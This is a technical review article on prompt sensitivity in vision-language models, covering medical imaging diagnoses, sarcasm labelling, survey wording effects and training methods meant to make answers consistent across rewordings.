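Paraphrasing a prompt always leaves some doubt about whether its meaning has changed, but reordering the answer options doesn't. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases, tumours that have spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory tests had confirmed every diagnosis. The models saw each scan as a series of image slices and had to choose one of the two diagnoses or "unsure".

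The researchers then reversed the slices, swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt, or reworded the prompt. Each cell gives the share of patients for whom the model's answer changed, first for scans taken with a contrast agent and then for T2 scans, which highlight fluid.

| Model | Slices reversed | Labels swapped | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6%, 14.4% | 5.6%, 11.1% | 5.6%, 8.9% |
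| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1%, 21.1% | 6.7%, 11.1% | 3.3%, 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8%, 16.7% | 14.4%, 16.7% | 8.9%, 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9%, 48.9% | 59.1%, 67.8% | 19.3%, 27.8% |

With 90 patients, 5.6% is five people, so random variation between runs could account for some of the smaller figures. MedGemma-27B's rates are far too high for that. On the contrast scans, it rarely answered "unsure" before the swap, and two unrelated guesses between two diagnoses would disagree about half the time. Its rate of 59% is higher, so either its answers partly followed the position of the labels or many of them became "unsure" after the swap.

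The prompt names the diagnoses in the instruction and again in the required output format. Khoramfar and colleagues swapped their order in each place separately. Swapping it only in the instruction changed up to 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers and up to 12.2% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Swapping it only in the output format changed up to 11.1% and 8.9%, respectively. The order in the output format can affect answers only by changing how the model produces its reply, which supports the idea that a model can have the right answer and still fail to give it.

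The study has mixed evidence on whether the models kept track of the tumour. The models also had to report which slices showed the lesion, and those reports stayed about as accurate while the diagnoses changed. A model could therefore find the same evidence each time and name a different disease, though Khoramfar and colleagues caution that the diagnosis may not depend on the reported slices. In contrast, reversing the slice order made GPT-5.4 place the lesion on the other side of the brain in up to 20.5% of T2 cases, even though the images were not mirrored. A readout problem can't explain this error, because what the model took from the scan had changed.

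### Do flips gather where the margin is small?

If most flips are near-ties, they show little about understanding. Suppose a rewording shifts the yes-minus-no margin $m$ by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $s$, whatever the margin was. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. MedGemma-4B's average shift of 1.63 corresponds to an $s$ of about 2.0. The formula then gives a 40% chance of a flip at a margin of 0.5, 16% at a margin of 2 and 2.5% at a margin of 4. Flips would be most common among close calls, but a fair number would come from margins of 2, where the model rates one answer about seven times as likely as the other.

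The 158 flips that Sadanandan and Behzadan patched suggest that many flips are not close calls. Patching moved the margin by 1.31 on average, about 45% of the way back, so the full distance between the two margins was about 2.9, or roughly 1.5 on each side of zero. At a margin of 1.5, the model favours one answer by more than four to one. Patching moved the margin more than halfway back in 62 cases, but only 23 answers returned to the original. In at least 39 cases, therefore, the margin moved more than halfway without crossing zero, which can happen only if it was larger under the paraphrase than under the original question. However, the set excludes hedged replies, so it may leave out some of the closest calls.

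None of these studies reports flip rates separately for small and large margins. Anyone with access to an open model's scores could do so by sorting questions by their margin under the original wording. Indirect evidence links flips to difficulty. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was less accurate on questions where its answer varied. In the MRI study, all four models were less accurate on T2 scans, and they also changed more answers on those scans in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table.

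But which questions are difficult seems to depend on the model. In *PSF-Med*, the average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07. If flips came mainly from X-rays that are hard for anyone to read, the same questions should cause flips in several models. Correlations between rare events are often low, though, so 0.07 is only moderate evidence against that explanation.

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested whether a VLM's unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. They used BLIP, ALBEF and BLIP-2, small or mid-sized VLMs that are now several generations old. A separate model saw the image and the VLM's answer and wrote up to five questions that should have the same answer. The more of these the VLM answered the same way, the more likely its original answer was to be right. The pattern held for ordinary questions, questions that need outside knowledge,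 and, most weakly, questions people had written to fool such models.

Many of the generated questions weren't paraphrases. For the answer "waves", for example, the question writer produced "what is crashing in the background?" The test therefore measured something looser than prompt stability. It worked as a warning, but that doesn't show that the models failed to understand equivalent wordings.

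Answers that stayed the same across all five questions were more often confident, but many low-confidence answers also stayed the same, and some confident answers changed. This is further evidence that small margins don't explain every flip.

Adding a consistency filter to confidence scores let BLIP answer fewer questions at the same error rate. When BLIP could abstain and had to keep its error rate to 20% on the outside-knowledge questions, confidence alone let it answer 25% of them. Among the questions with five matching answers, it could answer 44%, but those made up only about 40% of the set, so using both filters let it answer about 18% of all the questions. On the questions written to fool models, at a 30% error rate, BLIP could answer 9% of all questions but only 4% of the most consistent ones. Checking whether rewording changes the answer is therefore most useful when a company doesn't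 reveal its model's confidence scores, and it helps least when the model is wrong in the same way under every wording.

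## Is disagreement always an error? Sarcasm and other judgement tasks

A model that calls a captioned photograph sarcastic under one prompt wording and not sarcastic under another hasn't necessarily misread it, because thoughtful people may disagree about the same post. It is hard to tell whether the model's answer changes because the post is open to interpretation or simply because the phrasing changed.

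### The sarcasm study

Chen and colleagues tested whether models' sarcasm judgements vary with the phrasing of the prompt. They used the 2,409 test posts of MMSD2.0, a public collection of image-text posts, and 1,037 of the test posts are labelled sarcastic. They tested 12 openly available models from 2023 and 2024, with between 2 and 76 billion parameters.

Each model did four tasks. In the two-label task it called a post sarcastic or non-sarcastic, and in the three-label task it could also answer "neutral". In the sarcastic-reading task it looked for a sarcastic interpretation and scored from 0 to 1 how well that interpretation held up. In the literal-reading task it did the same for a sincere interpretation. Chen and colleagues turned the scores into labels, counting a post as sarcastic if its sarcastic reading scored above 0.5 or its literal reading scored below 0.5. With three surface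 rewordings of each prompt, the models gave almost 350,000 replies.

Krippendorff's alpha across the three wordings was higher on the two labelling tasks than on the two scoring tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the more nuanced reasoning that scoring requires. Lopsided labels, which can pull alpha down towards zero, probably contributed too. In Chen and colleagues' published counts, three of the 12 models gave one label to more than 95% of posts on the two-label task. Five did so on the sarcastic-reading task and six on the literal-reading task, leaving out posts with no clear label. The 0.5 cut-off also means that a small change in a score, such as from 0.52 to 0.48, changes the label.

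Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were less stable than those with more than 70 billion, but only two models, Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-76B, were that large. The small models SmolVLM-2B and Phi-3.5-vision were still fairly stable, as were the Qwen2-VL models of every size.

All 12 models saw the same posts and prompts, so ambiguity in the posts can't by itself explain why some changed their labels more than others. At least part of the instability must come from the models.

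Stable labels weren't always accurate either. Accuracy on the two-label task ranged from 43% to 78%, and six of the 12 models scored below the 57% they would have got by always answering "non-sarcastic". SmolVLM-2B's labels were fairly stable, but it called a larger share of the non-sarcastic posts sarcastic (65%) than of the sarcastic posts (57%).

### The neutral label

The three-label task was meant to show whether models notice ambiguity. No post received a neutral label from all 12 models, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that neutral cases are hard to detect reliably. But this result was almost inevitable, because LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a definite label to 99.79% of the posts. It can have labelled at most about five posts neutral, so all 12 models could only have agreed on a neutral label for those posts.

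At the other extreme, Qwen2-VL-7B left about 61% of posts without a definite label. It seems to have used "neutral" to mean "not sarcastic". Of the roughly 934 posts it did label definitely, it called all but one sarcastic, whereas on the two-label task it had called 54% of posts non-sarcastic. Most of the posts that models called neutral also carry the dataset's non-sarcastic label, which fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues instead see the Qwen models' use of "neutral" as openness to ambiguity.

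Qwen2-VL-72B used all three labels. It left 26% of posts undecided and was right on 80% of the others, compared with 78% on the two-label task. The gain is consistent with the model setting aside some of the harder posts, but it is too small to show that people would find those posts ambiguous.

### New wording or a new question

The study compares the three wordings of a task with each other, and it also compares one task with another. Only the first comparison tests stability, because asking whether a post is sarcastic is a different question from asking how defensible a sarcastic reading of it is.

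Chen and colleagues illustrate the second comparison with a post that pairs a picture of a car under repair with a caption about Valentine's Day. The dataset labels the post sarcastic, but Qwen2-VL-72B classified it as non-sarcastic when given two labels to choose from and neutral when given three. When asked for a sarcastic reading, the model pointed to the contrast between a day of affection and a mundane repair, and when asked for a literal one, it described the caption as humour. Chen and colleagues conclude that if a prompt can lead a model to justify several readings, rigid two-way labels are too crude.

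These answers don't contradict each other, because a post that people can take either way should get a high score for both readings. But some models gave high scores to nearly everything. The table shows the majority result over the three wordings of each task.

| Model | Called sarcastic, two labels | Sarcastic reading scored above 0.5 | Literal reading scored 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.3% | 62.6% | 88.5% |
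| InternVL2-76B | 45.8% | 52.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.9% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B rated both readings plausible on almost every post, so a model's ability to defend two readings does not show that a post is ambiguous. Llama-3.2-11B rated both readings implausible on at least nine posts in ten, so it probably gave low scores whatever the question was. Only the two largest models produced figures that could reflect differences between posts.

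In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (November 2026), Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. They also reworded some of the definitions without changing the rules. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of the definition itself, they compare the share of labels that changes under a rewording, which they call the "paraphrase floor", with the share that changes under a different definition.

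| Labels changed, texts about protest | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same definition, new wording | 5.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Different definition | 39.5% | 44.1% | 47.1% |

Many of the changes in the models' answers under a new definition were correct. For example, one text describes about a dozen people demonstrating outside a high school. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that requires three participants and rejected it under one that requires 50, citing that minimum.

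The direction of the changes also provides evidence for the legitimate-response argument. In 2024 the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, tightened its definition to exclude labour strikes. When given the newer definition instead of the older one, Gemma switched 264 texts from protest to not protest and only 10 the other way.

The paraphrase floor includes run-to-run variation as well as sensitivity to wording. When Mamaev and colleagues reran identical prompts on Claude Sonnet 5, 5.0% of its protest labels changed, which leaves about 7 percentage points attributable to rewording. On texts about assassinations, reruns changed 12.2% of labels and rewordings changed 12.1%, so rewording had no detectable additional effect. The reruns covered only 182 labels, so both rerun rates are rough.

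For hate speech, new definitions changed between 2.9% and 5.0% of labels and rewordings between 1.4% and 2.2%. These low rates are weak evidence of stability on a contested concept, because the models called at most 3.3% of the texts hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change.

A sarcasm test using this approach would give the model two definitions, each worded in two ways. One definition might cover any ironic remark, while the other might require a target of mockery. The two-label prompt that Chen and colleagues print tells the model to look for cues such as irony and exaggeration but doesn't define sarcasm, so when a rewording changes the label, the model may be using a different definition.

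### Telling phrasing from ambiguity

The sarcasm study lacks two pieces of data needed to answer its question. Chen and colleagues never ran the models without the pictures, so the models may be giving stable labels based on the caption alone. This is a real risk because the researchers report that models trained on an earlier version of the collection relied too much on telltale cues in the text. MMSD2.0 removes such cues, but only a text-only baseline could show that no others remain. The collection also has just one label per post, so it can't be used to measure how many people would disagree with that label.

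With several people's labels for each post, a tester could check whether the model's flips fall on the posts that divide people. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompts under which the model calls post $i$ sarcastic. The chance that two randomly drawn prompts, with repeats allowed, give different labels is

$$g_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is 0 if all the prompts agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Now let $U$ be the set of posts on which people agree unanimously. The share of the model's disagreement that falls on those clear posts is

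$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} g_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

If flips are unrelated to human disagreement, $S$ will be about equal to the share of posts that are clear. If flips are only a response to ambiguity, $S$ will be close to 0. Flips on the clear posts are hard to excuse as responses to ambiguity, because no one who labelled those posts saw a second reading.

Suitable data are starting to appear. *MuSaG* (2025), a set of German sarcasm recordings, has several annotators per item and a subset on which they all agreed. People also judged the transcript, sound and video separately, which is a human version of the test that removes the image. From the video alone, people reached an F1 score of 68.6 and the best model reached 58.5 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). *MuSaG* doesn't cover still images with captions, and a stability test would still need paraphrased prompts.

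### Do flips fall where people disagree?

The closest existing test uses text only. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. All three labelled every text separately. They then ran seven open models from 2024 and 2025 on the same texts with 64 versions of the prompt, and measured disagreement across the versions with the formula for $g_i$ above.

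For six of the seven models, answers varied more across prompts when the three people disagreed about the text. With GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies where people agreed relatively well, average disagreement between prompts was 0.041 on the unanimous texts and 0.165 on the others. Mistral 7B, one of the two oldest models, did not show this pattern.

Those averages are enough to work out $S$. The people were unanimous on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts, or 72%.

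| Model | Share of prompt disagreement on unanimous texts ($S$) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 54% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% |

Six models fall clearly below 72%, so their instability is more common on contested texts. But around half of it occurs on texts that all three people labelled the same way, so human disagreement explains only part of the models' sensitivity to prompts and a large part remains unexplained.

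The true share on clear texts is probably smaller than these figures, because three people can agree by chance. If 80% of people would answer yes to a text, three randomly chosen people will be unanimous 52% of the time. Ten labels per item would separate contested texts from clear ones much better.

The 64 prompts also aren't paraphrases, because Nakamura and colleagues built them by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition, the classification rules and a request to reason step by step. A prompt without the rules defines the task less precisely, which leaves more room for a model's label on a borderline text to vary. Nobody appears to have run the same analysis with checked paraphrases, or with images.

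They also found that some of the ambiguity came from the instructions. When the three people judged whether Cold War policy documents dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters, their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. It rose to about 0.64 after the researchers wrote clearer rules with guidance for mixed cases. Most of the newer models also agreed with the people more often, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. Low agreement on sarcasm might likewise reflect an unclear question more than an unavoidable difference of opinion.

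For images the link is less certain. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five people judge whether a statement follows from a caption, contradicts it or is left open by it. They later judged the same statement against the photograph that the caption describes. With the photographs, disagreement fell on 63 of the 225 statements and rose on 85, and all five people agreed on 92 (41%). The researchers had chosen statements that the captions left open, so ordinary questions about pictures would probably divide people less.

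Riedler and colleagues then tested 13 VLMs from five families, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The models' uncertainty, measured from the probabilities they gave the three options, correlated only weakly with the people's uncertainty. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports weak to moderate correlations, from 0.24 to 0.55, for eight image classifiers that don't take prompts. A rewording most easily changes a model's answer when its top options have similar probabilities, so if a model's uncertainty is only weakly related to human disagreement, its flips may be too.

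The people in the photograph study were also quite confident in their judgements. They rated their confidence at 4.76 out of 6 on average for photographs that split them three to two, compared with 5.41 for those on which they were unanimous. The disagreement seems to be between people who each hold a definite view. A model whose label changes with the wording of the prompt resembles a random draw from such a group, which is little help to a user who wants one consistent judge.

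### How people react to question wording

Human answers also depend on wording, so people who understand two equivalent questions may still answer them differently. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which one random half of a sample was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. If the two halves held similar views, at least 21% of people would have opposed allowing the speeches but not supported forbidding them.

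Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s, and others found similar gaps in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In an American survey from 1989, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them.

Everyone in these surveys presumably knew what "forbid" and "allow" mean. If "not allow" and "forbid" are equivalent, people can understand both questions and still answer them differently. If they aren't equivalent, the respondents were reacting to a real difference, and some pairs in stability tests may contain differences that are just as easy to miss. In either case, a flip alone doesn't prove that a model failed to understand.

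One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher, so people want stronger reasons before agreeing to it. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes this as a higher threshold for answers that support a ban. Another explanation is that people without a strong opinion endorse neither option. In both cases, the wording changes the answers of people near the cut-off, which resembles flips at small decision margins.

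The comparison has limits, because large effects are unusual. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, calls double-digit gaps the exception. In another 1989 experiment, about a speech by an "admitted communist", 34% of respondents would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Still, Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that while some wording changes mostly shift overall percentages, others, including changes in the tone of a word, can alter conclusions about how opinions relate to education.

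Surveys of this kind also don't measure a flip rate, because each person answers only one version. The gap between versions gives only a minimum for the share of people whose answers depend on the wording, since answers that change in opposite directions cancel out. To compare people with models, a researcher would have to ask the same people both versions, far enough apart in time that they don't simply repeat their first answer. The human study in *MM-R³* kept the question fixed and varied the image, so it doesn't measure a human flip rate for rewording either. Without that rate, no one can say whether a VLM that relabels 10% of posts after a rewording is less steady than a person.

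### Memes and emotions

Other studies have varied prompts on judgement tasks with images, but most report only overall scores. The broadest is by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MM-InstructEval*, who ran 45 models, 36 of them multimodal, on 16 datasets that include sarcasm, sentiment and hateful memes. They wrote ten instructions per task and defined a model's stability as the standard deviation of its accuracy across them:

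$$S_{md} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(acc_{mdi}-\overline{acc}_{md}\right)^2}$$

Here $acc_{mdi}$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on dataset $d$ with instruction $i$. Because the measure is based on accuracy, it misses changes in answers that cancel out. It also gives a perfect score of 0 to a model that calls every post sarcastic under every instruction. The ten instructions differ in layout, in trigger words such as "Question:" and in whether they list the options, so the measure reflects the effects of formatting as well as wording.

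*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) reports a similar result for meme classification. Two prompt settings gave F1 scores within 4 points of each other for every model, and within 1 point for Gemma-27B. This is reassuring for leaderboard comparisons, but it doesn't show how many individual memes changed labels.

Translating a prompt is a harder test of whether a model follows its meaning than lightly paraphrasing it. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) compared English and native-language prompts for detecting hateful memes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed about equally well with both, while the older InstructBLIP and CogVLM models were extremely sensitive to the language. Native-language prompts tended to make a model flag memes for containing slang or aggressive words, even when the cultural context was harmless or sarcastic. This is an error and not a second reasonable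 reading, even on a subjective task, because the model responded to individual words and went against what the meme meant in context.

Some tasks use rating scales instead of forced labels. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B predict ratings of the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers, using a base prompt and 13 variants that each changed one thing. The average error differed by at most 0.34 points between the best and worst prompts, though ratings of single pictures could have shifted more. A rating scale suits a task on which people differ, because a model can consistently give a middling score to a picture that divides viewers.

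## Does training for stability improve understanding?

Developers can train a model to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. If flips are a symptom of poor understanding, this training might improve understanding, or it might only reduce the flips. The flip rate falls in both cases, so a training study's other measurements are the main evidence of whether understanding improved.

### What the training rewards

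Sadanandan and Behzadan trained two medical VLMs, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, with a loss that pulls the answers to paraphrases together. The model sees an X-ray with a question and again with a paraphrase, and each time it assigns probabilities to yes and no. Training reduces the symmetric KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $p'$:

$$L = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)} + \sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

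With only two possible answers, this simplifies to

$$L = (p_{yes}-p'_{yes})(m-m')$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the decision margins. In the invented example of a paraphrase that raises the margin by 0.9, the loss is 0.20 if the margin goes from −0.4 to 0.5 and 0.06 if it goes from −3 to −2.1. The training therefore pushes hardest on the shifts most likely to cause a flip.

The loss does not use the correct answer. It is 0 for a model that reads every X-ray correctly under every wording, and also for a model that always says yes. Only further tests can show which of these a trained model has become more like.

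Sadanandan and Behzadan used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights $W$ alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, so the correction has few parameters. Their narrow dimension, the rank $r$, was 16, and the scaling constant $\alpha$ was 32. One version of MedGemma-4B had corrections in layers 15 to 19, totaling 0.1% of the model's parameters, and another had them in all 34 layers. The training X-rays came from the Boston collection.

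### Five layers or all of them

*PSF-Med* gives the results for X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. Each cell shows the per-paraphrase flip rate, then accuracy.

| Version of MedGemma-4B | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7%, 88.3% | 13.1%, 59.0% | 12.7%, 57.2% |
| Five layers trained | 4.2%, 89.9% | 7.5%, 82.1% | 8.5%, 74.7% |
| All layers trained | 3.3%, 84.3% | 10.3%, 40.0% | 5.8%, 53.5% |

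Both trained versions flipped less often than the original on all three sets. The all-layer version had the lowest flip rate in Boston, but its accuracy in Valencia fell to 40.0%, which is worse than guessing on yes/no questions. It did about as badly (41.5%) on the smaller bank of Valencia questions in *Consistent but Dangerous*, where the correct answer is yes 81% of the time. False alarms can explain at most 19 points of its 58.5% error rate, so it must have missed at least about half of the findings that were present.

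The five-layer version had fewer flips and higher accuracy everywhere, but on the Valencia bank it scored higher because the X-ray changed fewer of its answers. Its accuracy there rose 29 points, from 42.3% to 71.7%, while the share of its answers that changed when the image was removed fell by the same amount, from 57% to 28%. By the published counts, both the original and the trained version answered about 98% of these questions correctly from the text alone, so nearly every answer that the X-ray changed was a mistake.

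The gain on the larger Valencia set in *PSF-Med* may have the same cause, but the paper gives no text-only result for the trained versions on that set. If a similar share of that set's correct answers are yes, always answering yes would score about as well as the five-layer version, which scored 82.1%.

### Image use after training

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that LoRA training moves most answers into the "dangerous" cell of their four-cell scheme, which holds stable answers that don't change when the image is removed. Because only stable answers can fall in that cell, a fairer measure is the share of stable answers that do change when the image is removed, which readers can compute from the published counts.

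| Model | Boston: any-flip rate | Boston: stable answers that change without the image | Valencia: any-flip rate | Valencia: stable answers that change without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | 42.9% | 55% (31 of 56) | 81.7% | 51% (80 of 158) |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers | 20.4% | 27% (21 of 78) | 43.6% | 5% (23 of 486) |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers | 4.1% | 18% (17 of 94) | 23.8% | 20% (133 of 656) |
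| LLaVA-Rad, original | 30.8% | 6% (3 of 54) | 1.5% | 0% (0 of 721) |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 21.8% | 28% (17 of 61) | 25.4% | 40% (219 of 546) |

In Boston, training made both models more stable, but MedGemma's stable answers came to depend less on the X-ray and LLaVA-Rad's more. The groups are small, so the difference between MedGemma's 27% and 18% could be chance, but the other changes in Boston are too large to be. Those changes also don't arise only because training changes which answers count as stable. Across all Boston answers, stable or not, the share that changed without the image fell from 45% to 35% and 19% for the two MedGemma versions and rose from 21% to 32% for LLaVA-Rad.

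Sadanandan and Behzadan write in their abstract that LoRA "shifts a majority of samples into the Dangerous quadrant", but concede in their discussion that the outcome is "model-dependent". The recomputed shares support the second statement. Their explanation, that text shortcuts are the easiest way to remove sensitivity to wording, fits MedGemma. LLaVA-Rad hardly used the X-rays even before the training, so there may have been little reliance on images for LoRA to reduce.

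Relying more on the image didn't make LLaVA-Rad better at reading X-rays from another hospital. On the X-rays from Valencia, training for stability made the model less stable, flipping its answers on 186 of 732 questions instead of 11. The trained model gave 219 stable answers that changed when the image was removed, and all of them were wrong. Its overall accuracy fell from 82.6% to 61.7%. By the same calculation as for MedGemma, it would have scored about 96% on these questions without the X-rays.

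The counts also complicate the claim in *PSF-Med* that the all-layer version of MedGemma "memorizes text patterns". On the Valencia bank, the five-layer version relied least on the image for its stable answers. Only about 62% of the all-layer version's text-only answers were correct, so any patterns it had memorised didn't suit these questions.

### An add-on module

In *MM-R³*, Chou and colleagues trained a separate module and left the VLM unchanged. The module reads the combined vectors for the image and the question, condenses them and adds a short sequence of new vectors in front of the originals. The language model then answers from both the new and the original vectors. Chou and colleagues hoped the new vectors would carry the shared meaning of differently worded questions. Unlike the KL loss, this training uses correct answers. The training data were 16,894 pairs of an image and a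 reworded question, none of which appear in the test set.

The module made BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, both older models, more consistent without noticeably improving their accuracy. Consistency on reworded questions rose by 9.8 points for BLIP-2 and 10 for LLaVA-1.5, while LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. On OKVQA, an existing set of questions that need outside knowledge, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 58.04% to 57.12%.

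On another task, naming an object hidden behind a mask, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 55.3% and its consistency from 25.9% to 62.2%. The question was always the same, so this gain is little evidence about how the model handles changes in wording. Chou and colleagues attribute the gain to the models never having trained on pictures of this kind before the module's training, which supplied 30,003 of them.

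### Adapting to a single question

A model can also adapt while it is in use. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, take one test question in several wordings, let the model answer each, and adjust its weights for one to four steps so that the answers agree. The method needs no correct answers, but it does need access to the weights, which rules out closed commercial models. It combines two losses over $K$ wordings:

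$$L_{CE} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[CE(p_i,p_j)+CE(p_j,p_i)\right], \qquad L_{PL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}CE(\hat{y},p_k)$$

$CE$ is cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions agree and when they are concentrated on few answers. The first loss pulls every pair of answer distributions together. For the second loss, the method groups similar replies, takes the most frequent reply in the largest group as a provisional right answer $\hat{y}$, and trains the model to give that answer for every wording.

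| Model | Consistency, reworded questions | Accuracy, reworded questions | Accuracy, OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6% to 79.1% | 36.2% to 39.6% | 55.1% to 54.0% |
| LLaVA-Next | 49.2% to 85.2% | 42.9% to 44.7% | 54.7% to 56.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.8% to 93.6% | 66.7% to 72.1% | 54.1% to 58.6% |

The consistency gains were about three times those of the add-on module, and accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points. A majority vote could produce both results without changing what the model understands. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "copper". If a model answers "copper", "copper" and "yes" to three wordings, using the majority answer for all three raises its accuracy on that question from two thirds to 1. If it answers "copper", "steel" and "steel", the vote lowers its accuracy from one third to 0. Voting helps overall when right answers repeat more often than wrong ones.

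An experiment with LLaVA-Next suggests that most of the gain in consistency comes from the majority vote. On a set of reworded questions, the first loss alone raised consistency only from 52.3% to 52.9%, while the second, which uses the majority answer, raised it to 85.6%. The study compares its method with the unadapted model and with one trained on *MM-R³*'s data, but not with taking a majority vote without changing the weights.

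On the masked-object task, Qwen2-VL's consistency rose from 34.6% to 99.5%, while its accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 30.4%. The adapted model named the same object almost every time, but the name was wrong about 70% of the time.

The consistency scores also come from the same rewordings the model had just adapted to, so they don't show whether it would answer a new wording the same way. The OKVQA check partly addresses this, because the model adapted to three rewordings and then answered the original question, but the check measures only accuracy.

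### Putting the question before the image

Putting the image after the question doesn't change a prompt's meaning, but it can change a VLM's answer because the question tokens can't attend to an image that comes after them. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that InternVL2-8B scored 61.6% on MMStar with the image first and 35.5% with the question first. It scored 29.2% with no image, so the image added only 6.3 points when it came after the question.

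Their method resembles the previous one, but it treats the image-first answer as the target. It adjusts the weights for three to five steps to move the question-first answer towards that target, then resets the model before the next question. InternVL2-8B's question-first accuracy rose to 61.5%. Across three models and three benchmarks, the gains in the weaker order ranged from 4.1 to 26.1 points.

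The direction of training was essential. When Gupta and Gandelsman used a symmetric loss, which pulls each answer towards the other, question-first accuracy on MMStar reached only 45.3% and image-first accuracy slipped from 61.6% to 61.3%. A symmetric loss gives both answers equal weight, so a bad answer can make a good one worse. The one-way method is hard to apply to paraphrases because one wording is rarely so clearly better than another.

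A user can get nearly the same accuracy by putting the image first. Better understanding should also raise accuracy in the stronger order, where the gains were between 0 and 1.2 points. The largest gain, on a set of 765 questions, is about nine more correct answers.

Gupta and Gandelsman ran the text-only baseline only on unadapted models. The adapted model might have learned to repeat its target answers, which came from a run that used the image. Swapping the picture after adaptation would show whether it had. They did check captions of 500 photographs, where InternVL2-8B in the weaker order mentioned an absent object in 6.2% of captions after adaptation and 7.2% before, a difference of five captions.

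### Rewarding agreement

The best evidence that accuracy can rise along with consistency comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, had GPT-4.1 write pairs of related questions, with answers, for 5,000 photographs. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and called the resulting models ConVLM. An answer earned 1 point for being right and 0.5 for agreeing with the answer to the partner question, so a wrong answer could still earn half a point.

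The partner questions aren't paraphrases. For example, "Has the batter hit the ball?" is paired with "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?" In most photographs, a ball flying away from the batter has been hit and one flying towards the batter hasn't, but a fielder may be throwing the ball back. Nobody reviewed the training pairs, but human reviewers of a separate test set accepted 57% of GPT-4.1's pairs as written, corrected 22% and discarded 21%.

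| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Pairs answered consistently | Pairs with both answers right | Accuracy on V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary training on the same pairs | 72.6% | 67.0% | 57.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (ConVLM) | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, agreement reward only | 67.1% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on other data | 49.9% | 41.7% | 75.4% |

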